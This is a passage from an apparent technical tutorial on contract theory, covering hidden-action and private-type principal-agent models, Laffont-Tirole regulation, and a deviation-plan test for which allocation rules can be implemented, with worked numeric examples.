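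The price can still change the principal's choice. If the principal could see the work, action 3 would be best, leaving the principal $20. With hidden work, action 2 is better because it leaves $17, while action 3 leaves $16. The agent earns no rent in this case, but the total value falls from $20 to $17.

If c is 4, the cheapest way to induce action 2 is to pay $4 for the $10 outcome and $20 for the $30 outcome, an average of $12. The principal keeps $8, compared with $6 from action 1, while action 3 would need a payment of $56. So a principal who knows c wants action 2 from both types. To induce it, the gap between the payments must be between $4 and $14 for the low-cost agent and between $16 and $56 for the high-cost agent. These ranges don't overlap, so no single pair of payments induces action 2 from both types, which is a problem when c is private.

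### How much the outcomes reveal

The $14 payment follows from a formula in a 2019 conference tutorial by Dütting and Talgam-Cohen. Suppose working costs the agent C more than shirking, and the principal pays only for success. If success has probability π when the agent works and p when the agent shirks, the payment has to be C/(π − p). For action 3 against action 2, this is 7/(1 − ½) = $14. If three units of effort brought in $30 nine times out of ten, the payment would have to be 7/0.1 = $70, more than twice the reward.

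Inaccurate records have a similar effect. Suppose the principal's records swap the $10 and $30 outcomes one time in ten. Ten units of work then lead to a recorded $30 with probability 0.9, and three units with probability 0.5. The payment for a recorded $30 rises to 7/0.4 = $17.50, and the average payment for action 3 rises from $14 to $15.75. The tutorial credits Grossman and Hart with the general result that random recording errors like these never make an action cheaper to induce.

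The cheapest contract can also fail if the principal is slightly wrong about the probabilities. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) notes that optimal contracts rely on exact knowledge of the setting and are sensitive to small changes in it. Suppose the principal offers $14 to induce action 3, but three units of effort bring in $30 with probability 0.55 instead of 0.5. The agent then nets $4.70 on average from three units of effort and $4 from ten, so the agent chooses three units. The principal keeps $13.30 on average instead of the expected $16.

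### Why a better outcome can pay less

The cheapest contract for an action doesn't always pay more for higher rewards, though it does for actions 2 and 3 in the running example. Suppose an agent can take a free gamble that brings in $0 or $30 with equal probability, or do careful work that costs the agent $1 and always brings in $20. The principal prefers careful work, and the cheapest way to get it is to pay $1 for the $20 outcome and nothing for $0 or $30. The agent gets nothing for $30 because only the gamble can produce it.

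In the model, the principal's reward is therefore both the money that the two sides share and evidence of what the agent did. The cheapest contract depends on the evidence. With two actions, it pays only for the outcome whose probability under the action the principal wants is highest relative to its probability under the other action.

An agent may be able to manipulate a contract of this kind. If the agent can throw away $10 of a $30 reward, it would gamble, because gambling earns a payment of $1 half the time at no cost, while careful work earns nothing after subtracting the cost of effort. Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen give the similar example of a salesperson who might hide or cancel orders if a better result paid less.

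A principal can avoid this by using only payments that never fall as the reward rises. In the gambling example, this means paying $2 for both the $20 and the $30 outcomes, which doubles what the principal pays for careful work.

The *monotone likelihood ratio property* holds when a higher reward is always stronger evidence of a costlier action. It guarantees that payments in the best contract rise with the reward when there are two actions, but not when there are more, as an example in *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* shows. The table gives the probability of each reward under each action, and the payments in the best contract.

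| | Reward 1 | Reward 1.1 | Reward 4.9 | Reward 5 | Reward 5.1 | Reward 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost 0 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cost 1 | 0 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Cost 2 | 0 | 0 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Cost 2.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 |
| Best payments | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 3.93 | 2.04 | 0 |

The best contract induces the action that costs 2, for an average payment of 2.04. The action that costs 2.2 would add only 0.1 to the expected reward, less than the 0.2 it adds to the cost. Only that action can lead to a reward of 5.2, and it also makes 5.1 more likely, so paying well for those rewards would tempt the agent to choose it. The principal therefore pays most for a reward of 5, which is equally likely under both actions but less likely under the less costly ones. No contract whose payments rise with the reward, or that has fewer than three positive payments,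 can induce the same action for 2.04.

This can't happen if the monotone likelihood ratio property holds and each costlier action also creates more total value. The example violates the second condition because total value falls from 2.99 to 2.89 between the last two actions.

Contracts whose payments never fall as the reward rises can induce an action if and only if no lower-cost mixture of other actions is at least as likely to reach every reward level. This test is stricter than the one for general contracts, but the action with the highest total value always passes both, because such a mixture would bring at least as high an expected reward at a lower cost. The simplest contracts of this kind are linear and pay the agent a fixed share of the reward.

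## Cases where a hidden action leaves the monotonicity test intact

When an agent has both a private type and a hidden action, the problem sometimes reduces to one without a hidden action, and monotonicity is again a complete test. This can happen when the principal can infer the action from the outcome, alone or together with the reported type, or when the action matters only to the agent. It is worth checking for these cases before turning to a harder test.

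### When each action has its own outcome

Suppose three units of effort in the four-action example always brought in $20, instead of $10 or $30 with equal probability. Each effort level would then bring in a different reward, so the brand could tell from the reward how hard the influencer had worked. Alon and colleagues point out that their model reduces to Myerson's supplier problem in this case.

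For each reported cost, the brand pays only for the reward that the recommended effort produces. An influencer who does any other amount of work earns nothing, which is no better than staying idle. The only remaining way to lie is to report another type's cost and do that type's work, and the monotonicity test covers that case.

The brand can now get ten units from the $1 type for $13, as it could when it watched the work. It can also get three units from both types by paying $12 when the reward is $20 and nothing otherwise. No single contract could do that with the original probabilities.

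The rewards don't have to be certain, as long as no reward can follow from two different efforts. Even with a little overlap, a particular rule may still be implementable. Suppose three units of effort brought in $30 with probability p. Under the $13 contract, the $1 type would net 13p − 3 by doing three units and 3 by doing all ten, so the contract would still work if p were at most 6/13, or about 46%. In the original example p is 50%, just above that limit.

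### When the agent bears the whole cost

A hidden action can also leave the monotonicity test intact when the principal sees no evidence of it. Suppose a supplier's cost per unit is β, and effort e lowers it to β − e but costs the supplier e²/2. The principal sees only the number of units, q, and pays for them.

A supplier who has to deliver q units chooses e to minimise (β − e)·q + e²/2, so e = q and the total cost is βq − q²/2. The type β affects this cost only through βq, as in the ordinary supplier problem, so a rule is implementable exactly when q never rises with β.

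*Government Intervention in Production and Incentives Theory* (Caillaud, Guesnerie and colleagues, 1987) makes the same point about regulated firms in general. A firm that bears all of its costs chooses the socially best effort for its output. Hidden effort is a problem only when the regulator observes the cost and may end up paying part of it.

### A regulator who sees the cost but not the effort

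Laffont and Tirole (1986), in *Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms*, studied that situation. In its simplest version, a firm carries out one project at a cost of

C = β − e,

where β is what the project would cost without any effort to save money, and e is the saving. The firm knows β and chooses e. The regulator sees only C, so a low cost could mean an easy project or a hard-working firm. The regulator reimburses C and pays a transfer t on top. Effort costs the firm ψ(e), which rises at an increasing rate, so the firm's payoff is t − ψ(e).

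If the firm couldn't influence its cost, reimbursement alone would solve the regulator's problem, because the firm would gain nothing by lying about β. But a firm that is always fully reimbursed has no reason to reduce its cost.

The regulator can instead ask the firm to report β and set a cost target C(β′) for each report β′. To hit that target, a firm of type β has to exert effort β − C(β′), so its payoff is

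t(β′) − ψ(β − C(β′)).

The target serves as the allocation. The firm's type and the target together determine how much effort the firm makes, so it no longer chooses effort separately. Caillaud and colleagues therefore class the model as a problem of private information, even though the regulator never sees the effort.

Single crossing holds because ψ rises at an increasing rate. Loosening the target by a dollar saves the firm about ψ′(e), and a firm with a higher β saves more because it needs more effort to hit any given target. The rule is therefore implementable exactly when the target C never falls as β rises. Effort, measured in dollars of savings, may rise with β, but by no more than one dollar for each dollar of β.

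With ψ(e) = e²/2, the match with Myerson's buyer is exact. Expanding the square turns the payoff into

β·C(β′) − [C(β′)²/2 − t(β′)] − β²/2.

The last term does not depend on the report. The rest is the utility of a buyer with value β who receives C(β′) and pays the amount in brackets.

The reduction requires C to be an exact function of the type and the effort. In the four-action example it is not, since a $10 reward can follow one unit of effort or three, even if the brand knows the influencer's cost. Laffont and Tirole's regulator controls the firm's output as well as its cost. Caillaud and colleagues note that with several such variables, having each move in the right direction as the type changes is still sufficient for implementation but no longer necessary.

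### The best effort for each type

Laffont and Tirole's regulator raises money through taxes, which distort the economy, so each dollar paid to the firm costs society 1 + λ dollars. Let U be the firm's payoff, its information rent. Since t = ψ(e) + U, the total social cost of the project is

(1 + λ)·(β − e + ψ(e)) + λU.

A regulator who knew β would leave the firm no rent and choose the effort at which ψ′(e) = 1, where an extra dollar of savings costs the firm a dollar's worth of effort.

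When β is private, a firm whose β is slightly lower can hit the same target with that much less effort. The rent therefore grows at the rate ψ′(e) as β falls, starting from zero for the highest type. Raising the effort of type β a little saves 1 − ψ′(e) on firms of that type, but it adds ψ″(e) to the rent of every firm with a lower β. With F and f for the distribution and density of β, the two effects balance when

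ψ′(e) = 1 − [λ/(1 + λ)]·[F(β)/f(β)]·ψ″(e).

Suppose β is uniform between $2 million and $3 million, ψ(e) = e²/2 and λ = 0.25. The weight λ/(1 + λ) is then 0.2, and the condition becomes

e = 1 − 0.2(β − 2).

The target is C = β − e = 1.2β − 1.4, which rises with β, so the rule passes the test. The table gives the results in millions of dollars.

| β | Effort | Target cost C | Firm's cost of effort | Rent | Transfer t | Regulator pays in all |
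|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| 2.5 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.405 | 0.425 | 0.83 | 2.43 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 | 2.52 |

Only the firm with the lowest β makes the full effort of 1. If that firm claimed a β of 3, its cost target would be higher than its cost with no effort. Even if it could raise its cost to the target for free, it would collect only 0.32 instead of 0.9.

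### Replacing the targets with straight lines

The regulator can do without reports by publishing the transfer as a function T(C) of the observed cost. The firm then chooses the C at which one more dollar of savings earns exactly what the effort costs, so T′(C) = −ψ′(e). If effort falls as β rises, it also falls as C rises along the curve. The curve therefore slopes down and gets flatter, which makes it convex. In the example,

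T(C) = (7 − C)²/12 − 1.6.

A convex curve lies above its tangents, so the regulator can replace it with a menu of those tangents, each a contract linear in cost. The firm with β = 2 takes t = 2.4 − C, a fixed price of $2.4 million for the whole project. The others share their costs with the regulator. The firm with β = 2.5 takes t = 2.27 − 0.9C and bears 90% of its cost, and the firm with β = 3 takes t = 2.08 − 0.8C and bears 80%. The table shows what each firm would net from each contract if it chose its effort freely.

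| β | Bears 100% | Bears 90% | Bears 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.900 | 0.875 | 0.800 |
| 2.5 | 0.400 | 0.425 | 0.400 |
| 3 | −0.100 | −0.025 | 0 |

Each firm does best with its own contract, even though it can now take another type's contract and also choose a different cost.

A firm that bears a share s of its cost chooses effort e so that ψ′(e) = s, whatever its β. Its payoff is then a constant set by the contract minus s·β, as in the supplier problem, with s as the amount of work. A menu of linear contracts therefore works only if s, and with it effort, never rises with β.

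Rigid targets can implement some rules that tangent lines can't. Suppose effort is e = 0.8 + 0.2(β − 2), so it rises from 0.8 at β = 2 to 1 at β = 3. Cost still rises with β, from 1.2 to 2, so rigid targets can implement the rule. With tangent lines, though, each firm would prefer the other's contract. The β = 3 firm would net 0.1 instead of 0, and the β = 2 firm would net 1 instead of 0.9. Changing the fixed parts of the contracts can't help, because the lower-cost firm would still bear a smaller share of its cost.

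In the best rule, effort falls with β if F(β)/f(β) never falls and ψ″ is roughly constant. *Menus of Linear Contracts in Procurement with Type-Dependent Reservation Utility* (Evans, 2010) shows how the result can fail even then. It considers firms that could earn more elsewhere if their β is low, such as drug companies that could sell in a private market instead of to the government. A high-cost firm may then want to understate β to collect compensation for outside profits it doesn't have. A menu of lines still works if those profits, as a function of β, satisfy a convexity condition. If the function is concave, the best rule may be one that no menu of lines can implement. Evans also quotes a later book in which Laffont and Tirole warn against treating linearity as a general rule.

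A regulator sometimes doesn't need a full menu. In the example, a single fixed price of $2.5 million gets an effort of 1 from every firm and achieves about 98% of the best menu's gain over plain reimbursement. William Rogerson showed in 2003 that when costs are uniformly distributed, a choice between a fixed price and full reimbursement secures at least three quarters of the best contract's surplus. In *Simple Cost-Sharing Contracts* (2007), Chu and Sappington find that this pair can do badly when high costs are relatively likely, and that replacing the fixed price with a linear cost-sharing contract secures more than 73% of the gain in all the settings they consider.

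### What happens when the cost is noisy

A contract that pays only if the cost exactly equals the target fails if the accounts contain errors or bad luck changes the cost. Caillaud and colleagues call this mechanism "knife-edged". Contracts whose transfer is linear in the observed cost avoid this problem. Suppose the observed cost is β − e + ε, where ε is noise that averages zero whatever the firm does. The average transfer under each linear contract depends only on the average cost, so a risk-neutral firm picks the same contract and effort as it would without noise. The regulator doesn't need to know anything else about the noise.

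Caillaud, Guesnerie and Rey (1992) generalise this in *Noisy Observation in Adverse Selection Models*. They show that linear schedules can implement a given mechanism under any unbiased noise, while quadratic schedules require the principal to know the variance of the noise. Picard (1987) had already studied this combination of problems in *On the design of incentive schemes under moral hazard and adverse selection*.

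In the example, if the regulator used the curve T(C) itself and the noise had a standard deviation of $300,000, the average transfer would be too high by the variance divided by 12, which is $7,500. The excess is the same whatever cost the firm aims for, so it doesn't affect the firm's choice, and the regulator can deduct it if it knows the variance.

Quadratic schedules can also implement some rules that linear schedules can't. For example, without noise, the transfer 2.5 − (C + 2)²/8 implements the rule in which effort rises with β. With noise, the average transfer is too low by an eighth of the noise's variance, and the regulator can add that amount back.

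Risk neutrality matters here because a firm that bears 80% to 100% of its cost also bears that share of any extra cost caused by bad luck. A risk-averse firm would want compensation for that risk. Evans reports that Laffont and Tirole's linear result doesn't hold in general for such firms.

Linear contracts also work only if the regulator can collect money from the firm after a large overrun. Under the contract for β = 3, the transfer falls to zero at a cost of $2.6 million, $400,000 above the target. If the firm can't pay anything back, further overruns cost it nothing, so it has less reason to avoid them. When the noise is bounded, the regulator can avoid this problem by raising every transfer equally, but every firm then keeps more rent, and a different rule may be better.

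*Optimal Contracts under Moral Hazard, Adverse Selection and Limited Liability* (Martimort, Poudou and Thomas, 2025) studies a buyer facing a risk-neutral seller with a private marginal cost, hidden effort and limited liability. The best contract always combines features of the moral hazard and adverse selection problems, even when effort and production are technologically separate. Compared with the case in which only effort is hidden, the most efficient sellers may work closer to the ideal amount, or even reach it, while the least efficient fall further short. The least efficient sellers may also all get the same contract, even where the buyer would have given them different ones if effort were not an issue.

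## Testing a rule when type and action are both hidden

None of those shortcuts works in the four-action example when the influencer's cost is private, because the brand can't infer the effort from the reward and can't ignore the effort. Alon and colleagues worked out how to test an allocation rule in this setting. Their model is the same as the earlier hidden-action model, except that only the agent knows c, the cost per unit of effort.

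### The order of moves

The principal and the agent move in this order:

1. The principal announces the allocation rule x and the payment rule t, and commits to both.
2. The agent, who already knows c, reports some cost s. The report determines the recommended action x(s) and a list of payments, one for each outcome.
3. The agent takes an action k, which may differ from x(s), and bears the cost c·γₖ.
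4. The outcome occurs, and the principal pays the amount listed for it.

Let T(s, k) be the average payment to an agent who reports s and takes action k. For an agent who reports c honestly and takes the recommended action, write T(c) for the average payment and e(c) for the units of effort. The contract is incentive compatible if

T(c) − c·e(c) ≥ T(s, k) − c·γₖ for every type c, every report s and every action k.

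This *double incentive constraint* covers a false report, a different action, or both. With two types and four actions, there are 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 inequalities, two of which compare honest and obedient behaviour with itself.

If the agent reports $1, the contract from the start of this report recommends ten units and pays $14 for the $30 outcome. If the agent reports $4, the contract recommends one unit and pays $4 for the $10 outcome. The table shows what the agent nets in all sixteen cases.

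| True cost and report | Idle | 1 unit | 3 units | 10 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost $1, reports $1 | $0 | −$1 | $4 | **$4** |
| Cost $1, reports $4 | $0 | $3 | −$1 | −$10 |
| Cost $4, reports $4 | $0 | **$0** | −$10 | −$40 |
| Cost $4, reports $1 | $0 | −$4 | −$5 | −$26 |

The bold entries mark honest and obedient behaviour. Neither type can do better than its bold entry anywhere in its two rows, so the contract is incentive compatible, with ties again broken in the principal's favour.

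### Honesty and obedience together

A principal could also use procedures that never mention costs, such as a menu of contracts with neutral names. Myerson's 1982 extension of the revelation principle shows that a direct mechanism can produce any equilibrium outcome of any procedure, including these, with everyone reporting honestly and following the recommendation.

Suppose a brand offers every influencer $4 for the $10 outcome and $20 for the $30 outcome, and asks for ten units of effort. An influencer with a cost of $1 per unit does the ten units and nets $10, which is more than the $9 from three units. An influencer with a cost of $4 per unit ignores the request and does three units, which breaks even. In the equivalent direct mechanism, the brand asks each influencer for their cost, offers the same payments whatever the answer, and recommends ten units to the $1 type and three to the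 $4 type. Both types obey because the brand recommends what they would have done anyway.

The general proof extends the earlier one, which covered only reports. In the version in Myerson's Nobel lecture, a mediator takes an honest report and works out the lie that the person would have told in the original procedure. The mediator then works out how the procedure would have responded and what the person would have done next, obediently or not, and recommends that action. The person can't gain by lying or disobeying, for the same reason as in the earlier proof.

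In Myerson's 1982 model, the principal can choose by lottery from a finite list of options, and the best mechanism solves a linear programme. *Generalized Principal-Agency* (Gan, Han and colleagues, 2022) extends the approach to principals who choose from a convex set of options, such as all possible lists of payments. In both versions, the constraint against misreporting assumes that an agent who lies then takes the action that is best for them, whatever the principal recommends.

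### Why monotonicity is still necessary

An agent who reports s can always go on to do the work recommended for s. So for any two types c and s, the double incentive constraint includes

T(c) − c·e(c) ≥ T(s) − c·e(s)

T(s) − s·e(s) ≥ T(c) − s·e(c).

Adding these cancels the payments, as it did when the principal could see the effort, and leaves

(s − c)·(e(c) − e(s)) ≥ 0.

If s is the higher cost, e(s) can't exceed e(c). The rule must therefore be monotone.

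For example, suppose the brand wants one unit from the $1 type and three from the $4 type. The $1 type reports honestly only if the pay for three units is at most $2 more than the pay for one, while the $4 type does so only if it is at least $8 more.

Hiding the action only adds constraints. If a contract implements a rule when the principal can't see the effort, a principal who can see it could implement the same rule by paying T(c) for the recommended effort and nothing for any other. So a rule that fails Myerson's test for suppliers can't be implemented when the effort is hidden either.

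### A monotone rule that no contract can implement

Now suppose the brand wants three units of effort (action 2) from both types. This rule assigns both types the same action, so it is monotone. If the brand could see the effort, it could pay $12 for three units. The $4 type would break even and the $1 type would net $9.

If the effort is hidden, no single contract works for both types. As calculated earlier, the gap between the payments for the $10 and $30 outcomes would have to be between $4 and $14 for the $1 type and between $16 and $56 for the $4 type, and these ranges don't overlap.

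Offering each type its own contract doesn't help. Each type can claim to be the other and still do three units, so the contract meant for the $4 type must pay the same average amount, T, for three units as the other contract does.

- The $4 type must not prefer to do one unit, which would save $8 of effort. The payment for the $10 outcome can therefore be at most T − 8.
- The $1 type must not prefer to claim a cost of $4 and do ten units, which would take $7 more effort. The payment for the $30 outcome can therefore be at most T + 7.

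Three units bring in $10 or $30 with equal probability, so these two payments add up to 2T. But the limits add up to 2T − 1, so no payments satisfy both limits.

A lottery over contracts doesn't help either. The $4 type sees which contract it has drawn before choosing its effort, so the first limit applies to each contract in the lottery, and therefore on average. The second limit also applies on average, so the two still contradict each other.

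The brand could induce each type to do three units if it knew that type's cost, and the rule is monotone, so it passes both of the older tests. It is the only rule in this example that passes both and still cannot be implemented. Of the 16 ways to assign four actions to two types, 10 are monotone, and each of the other nine can be implemented with a single contract for both types.

| Effort from $1 type | Effort from $4 type | Payments for $10 and $30 |
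|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $0, $0 |
| 1 | 0 | $1, $0 |
| 1 | 1 | $4, $0 |
| 3 | 0 | $1, $5 |
| 3 | 1 | $4, $8 |
| 3 | 3 | none |
| 10 | 0 | $0, $14 |
| 10 | 1 | $4, $18 |
| 10 | 3 | $4, $20 |
| 10 | 10 | $0, $56 |

Offering separate contracts can be cheaper than offering a single one. To get ten units from the $1 type and one from the $4 type, a single contract has to pay $18 for the $30 outcome, while the two-contract menu pays $14.

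### Why separate checks miss the problem

A designer might check honesty and obedience separately. To check honesty, the designer assumes that an agent who lies about their type still does the work recommended for the reported type. To check obedience, the designer assumes that the agent has reported honestly.

Suppose the brand wants three units from both types. It offers $5 and $19 for the two outcomes after a report of $1, and $4 and $20 after a report of $4. Both contracts pay $12 on average for three units. The table shows what each type nets.

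| True cost and report | 1 unit | 3 units | 10 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost $1, reports $1 | $4 | **$9** | $9 |
| Cost $1, reports $4 | $3 | $9 | $10 |
| Cost $4, reports $4 | $0 | **$0** | −$20 |
| Cost $4, reports $1 | $1 | $0 | −$21 |

The rule passes the honesty check because neither type gains by lying and then doing three units, and it passes the obedience check because neither gains by reporting honestly and then doing a different amount of work. But both types gain by combining the two. The $1 type nets $10 instead of $9 if it claims a cost of $4 and does ten units, and the $4 type nets $1 instead of nothing if it claims a cost of $1 and does one unit.

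The $16 gap in the second contract stops a high-cost agent from slacking. A low-cost agent with that contract would work harder than the brand wants, because a bonus that is just enough for someone with a cost of $4 per unit is more than enough for someone with a cost of $1. The brand keeps the gap in the $1 type's own contract down to $14 to prevent this, but the $1 type can get the larger gap by lying about its cost. Lying doesn't benefit an agent who then does as recommended, so the contracts still pass the honesty check.

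Chade and Swinkels (2021), in *Disentangling Moral Hazard and Adverse Selection*, observe that the agent's possible deviations lie along a single line when only the type or only the effort is hidden. When both are hidden, the agent can combine any misreport with any effort, and no equally simple characterisation was available. Castro-Pires, Kattwinkel and Knoepfle (2025), in *Who and How?*, deal with this by having the mechanism also specify what each type should do after each possible misreport. In their model, the agent can choose any probability distribution over outcomes, at a cost that depends on the type.

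### How different two types can be

The same argument works for any two costs a and b, where a is the lower. In the contract meant for b, the payment for the $10 outcome can be at most T − 2b, and the payment for the $30 outcome at most T + 7a. These must add up to at least 2T, so the two types can both do three units only if

b ≤ 3.5a.

If b is within this limit, a single contract that pays b for the $10 outcome and 5b for the $30 outcome is enough. The average payment is 3b, which just covers the b type's cost. The gap between the payments is 4b, the smallest that stops this type from slacking, and it is no more than the 14a that would make the a type do ten units. With a = $1 and b = $3.50, the payments are $3.50 and $17.50. If b were $4, it would be slightly too high, because the gap would be $16 and the limit is $14.

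The limit depends on how much effort the neighbouring actions take. Suppose an action that takes γ units has the same outcome probabilities as a gamble between a harder action, with probability p, and an easier one, with probability 1 − p. If the harder action takes γ₊ units and the easier one γ₋, two types can share the middle action only if

b/a ≤ p·(γ₊ − γ) / [(1 − p)·(γ − γ₋)].

With p = ½ and efforts of 1, 3 and 10, the right side is 7/2 = 3.5. If the middle action took two units of effort, the right side would be 8. If it took six, the right side would be 0.8, and since b/a can't be below 1, no type could be induced to take the middle action, as the one-action test also showed.

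The failure can also occur when the agent has many possible actions. In one family of examples in Castro-Pires and colleagues, the agent in effect chooses the chance p of success. In a simple version, effort costs c·p²/2, where c is either $100 or $125, so an agent who gets a bonus w for success chooses p = w/c. Suppose the principal wants a 50% chance of success from the low-cost agent and 45% from the high-cost agent. This rule is monotone, and it requires bonuses of $50 and $56.25, respectively.

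The principal can also pay each type a fixed amount. When honesty and obedience are checked separately, both hold if the low-cost agent's fixed payment is between $2.69 and $3.28 higher than the high-cost agent's. But a low-cost agent who claims to have the high cost and gets the larger bonus would raise the chance of success to 56.25%, and preventing this requires a difference of at least $3.32. A high-cost agent who claims to have the low cost would choose a 40% chance of success, and preventing this requires a difference of at most $2.66. No fixed payments satisfy both conditions.

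Here the rule is implementable only if the low-cost agent's bonus is at least as large as the high-cost agent's. The high-cost agent's chance of success can therefore be at most 40%, since 125 × 0.4 = 50. Chade and Swinkels give a similar condition for risk-averse agents, which requires a more able agent to face a higher marginal cost of effort at the recommended level. In their model, this condition is sufficient for the contracts they construct to be incentive compatible. It is also necessary when outcome probabilities change linearly with effort, as in this example.

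### The full test

For a finite number of types, Alon and colleagues give a necessary and sufficient condition for a rule to be implementable. Suppose there is one agent of each type. A *deviation plan* tells each agent which type to report and which action to take, possibly at random. Let λ(c, s, k) be the probability that type c reports s and takes action k. These probabilities sum to 1 for each type c.

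A rule x is implementable if and only if no deviation plan meets both of these conditions:

1. For every report s and outcome j, Σ λ(c, s, k)·Fₖⱼ, summed over all types c and actions k, is at least the probability of outcome j under the recommended action x(s).
2. The total cost of effort is lower than under honest and obedient behaviour: Σ λ(c, s, k)·c·γₖ, summed over all c, s and k, is less than Σ c·e(c), summed over all c.

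Under the first condition, the principal sees each combination of report and outcome at least as often, on average, as if everyone were honest and obedient, so the agents collect at least as much in total, whatever the payments are. Under the second, the total cost of their actions is lower. At least one type must therefore gain by deviating.

When the brand wants three units from both types, the following plan meets both conditions. The $1 type always does ten units, the $4 type always does one unit, and each tosses a coin to decide whether to report $1 or $4. Each report then comes from one agent on average, who is equally likely to be either type, so the outcome after it is equally likely to be $10 or $30, just as it would be with three units of effort. The total cost is 10 × 1 + 1 × 4 = $14, compared with 3 × 1 + 3 × 4 = $15 if both types report honestly and do three units.

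A single agent gains nothing by tossing a coin between one and ten units, because that takes more effort on average than three units. With two types, the cheap agent can do all the ten-unit jobs and the expensive agent all the one-unit jobs. If the cheap agent's cost per unit is a and the expensive agent's is b, this plan costs 10a + b instead of 3a + 3b, so it costs less exactly when b > 3.5a.

As with a single buyer, the test doesn't depend on the probabilities of the types, because each type has to be willing to be honest however rare it is.

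### Deriving the test from the linear programme

As in the one-action test, a rule can be implemented exactly when a linear programme in the payments has a solution. The constraints are now the double incentive constraints.

One direction takes a few lines. Suppose a deviation plan meets both conditions. Multiply the constraint for each c, s and k by λ(c, s, k) and add them all up. The result is

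Σ T(c) − Σ λ(c, s, k)·T(s, k) ≥ Σ c·e(c) − Σ λ(c, s, k)·c·γₖ.

The left side is what honest agents collect minus what the deviating agents collect. It is at most zero because the first condition holds and payments aren't negative. The right side is the effort cost that the plan saves, which is positive by the second condition. So no payments can satisfy all the constraints. For the plan above, the sum is 0 ≥ 1.

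Conversely, suppose no payments satisfy the constraints. By linear programming duality, some non-negative weights on the constraints then produce a contradiction of this kind. These weights might not form a deviation plan, because each type's weights need not sum to 1. Alon and colleagues fix this by dividing all the weights by the largest total for any type, then adding weight on honest and obedient behaviour for each type until its total is 1. The added weight changes both sides of each condition equally, so the contradiction remains.

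The earlier proof that separate contracts don't help shows how this works. It used three constraints, each with a weight of 1:

- the $1 type doesn't gain by claiming $4 and doing ten units;
- the $4 type doesn't gain by reporting honestly and doing one unit;
- the $4 type doesn't gain by claiming $1 and doing three units.

The weights total 2 for the $4 type and 1 for the $1 type. Dividing by 2 leaves the $1 type with a total of ½, so its remaining ½ goes to honest and obedient behaviour. The $1 type is then honest and obedient half the time and otherwise claims $4 and does ten units. The $4 type reports honestly and does one unit half the time, and otherwise claims $1 and does three units. The principal again sees both reports equally often, with $10 and $30 equally likely after each. This plan costs 6.50 + 8 = $14.50, so it also proves that the rule isn't implementable, though it saves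 less than the first plan.

### When the first condition is an equality

The first condition is an inequality, but every plan that satisfies it does so with equality, provided that all the outcomes are counted. Adding up the condition for a report s over all outcomes shows that, on average, at least one agent makes that report. There are as many agents as possible reports, and each agent makes one report, so each report comes from exactly one agent on average. The outcome probabilities after each report then have the same total under the plan as under honesty, so one outcome can be more likely than under honesty only if another is less likely, which the condition rules out. The principal's records therefore look the same on average under the plan as under honesty.

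This also explains why requiring non-negative payments doesn't change which rules are implementable. Allowing negative payments would turn the inequality in the dual into an equality, but that inequality already implies equality.

The equality fails if the principal won't pay for the $0 outcome, because that outcome then drops out of the test. Suppose the two costs are $1 and $1.20, and the principal wants ten units from the $1 type and none from the other. The $1 type won't do ten units unless the $30 outcome pays at least $14. The $1.20 type could then claim a cost of $1, do three units and net at least $7 − $3.60 = $3.40. The principal can keep the $1.20 type honest by paying it $3.40 to stay idle, and the $1 type still prefers the $4 it nets from ten units.

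If the principal won't pay for idleness, the rule isn't implementable. In the deviation plan, both types report $1 and do three units. After a report of $1, the $30 outcome occurs once on average, as it does under honesty, and the $10 outcome, which never occurs under honesty, also occurs once. The plan costs $6.60, while honest behaviour costs $10. No one reports $1.20, so the $0 outcome does not appear, but the principal would have paid nothing for it.

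### The two older tests as special cases

With only one type, the agent has nothing to misreport, so a deviation plan is a mixture of actions. The two conditions then describe a mixture that gives the same outcome probabilities as the recommended action at a lower cost, which the one-action test rules out.

If every action has its own outcome, a plan that leaves the records unchanged must have every agent who reports s do the work recommended for s, so it can only change who does which job. Suppose the rule gives one unit of work to the $1 type and three units to the $4 type. The total cost is $1 + $12 = $13, but it would be $3 + $4 = $7 if the two types swapped jobs, so the rule fails the test. By the earlier argument about swaps, no reassignment is cheaper exactly when the rule is monotone.

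Alon and colleagues prove this for a principal who only decides which types to buy from. They treat the deviation plan as a matching between true types and reports, which can split a type among several reports. If some matching has a lower cost, then some type the principal doesn't buy from has a lower cost than one it does buy from, and swapping those two also saves money.

With several types and hidden actions, a plan can reassign jobs among types and also replace a job with a mixture of others. In the example with three units for each type, a plan must do both to lower the total cost. Reassigning the jobs alone saves nothing because they are the same, and replacing one type's three units with a coin toss between one and ten units raises that type's cost. The total cost falls only when both jobs are replaced with coin tosses and the cheaper agent does the ten-unit half of each.

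### Running the test

The number of constraints is the number of types squared times the number of actions. With 100 types, four actions and three outcomes, the linear program has 40,000 inequalities in 300 unknown payments. A solver's running time is polynomial in the number of types, actions and outcomes. The solver returns payments that implement the rule if any exist, and otherwise the dual solution gives a deviation plan that anyone can check by hand.

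Minimising the principal's average payment under the same constraints gives the cheapest way to implement the rule. This step depends on the probabilities of the types. If the rule assigns ten units to the $1 type and one unit to the $4 type, the cheapest payments are the $14 and $4 in the original contract. When the types are equally likely, the principal keeps $11 on average, $0.50 less than if it could see the effort.

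The $1 type earns a rent of $4 under this contract. It could net $3 by claiming a cost of $4 and doing one unit, or $4 by reporting honestly and doing three units. The agent can't do both, so the principal only has to match the larger amount. The total rent here is therefore less than the sum of the rents from the private cost and the hidden effort.

The derivation doesn't require the type to be a single number. It also works if each type has its own cost for each action, or its own outcome probabilities. *Matching Tasks to Agents* (2026), for example, studies agents with private information about both their effort costs and their chances of success. In such cases the designer can still test any given rule by solving the linear programme. But the proof that implementable rules are monotone relies on costs of the form c·γₖ, so the designer can no longer use monotonicity to rule out most candidate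 rules first.

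## The same test for a continuous range of types

An influencer's cost per unit of effort could be any amount, not just $1 or $4. Alon and colleagues show that the designer still only has to check a few costs, although the linear programme seems to need infinitely many constraints.

### Why the rule must be a step function

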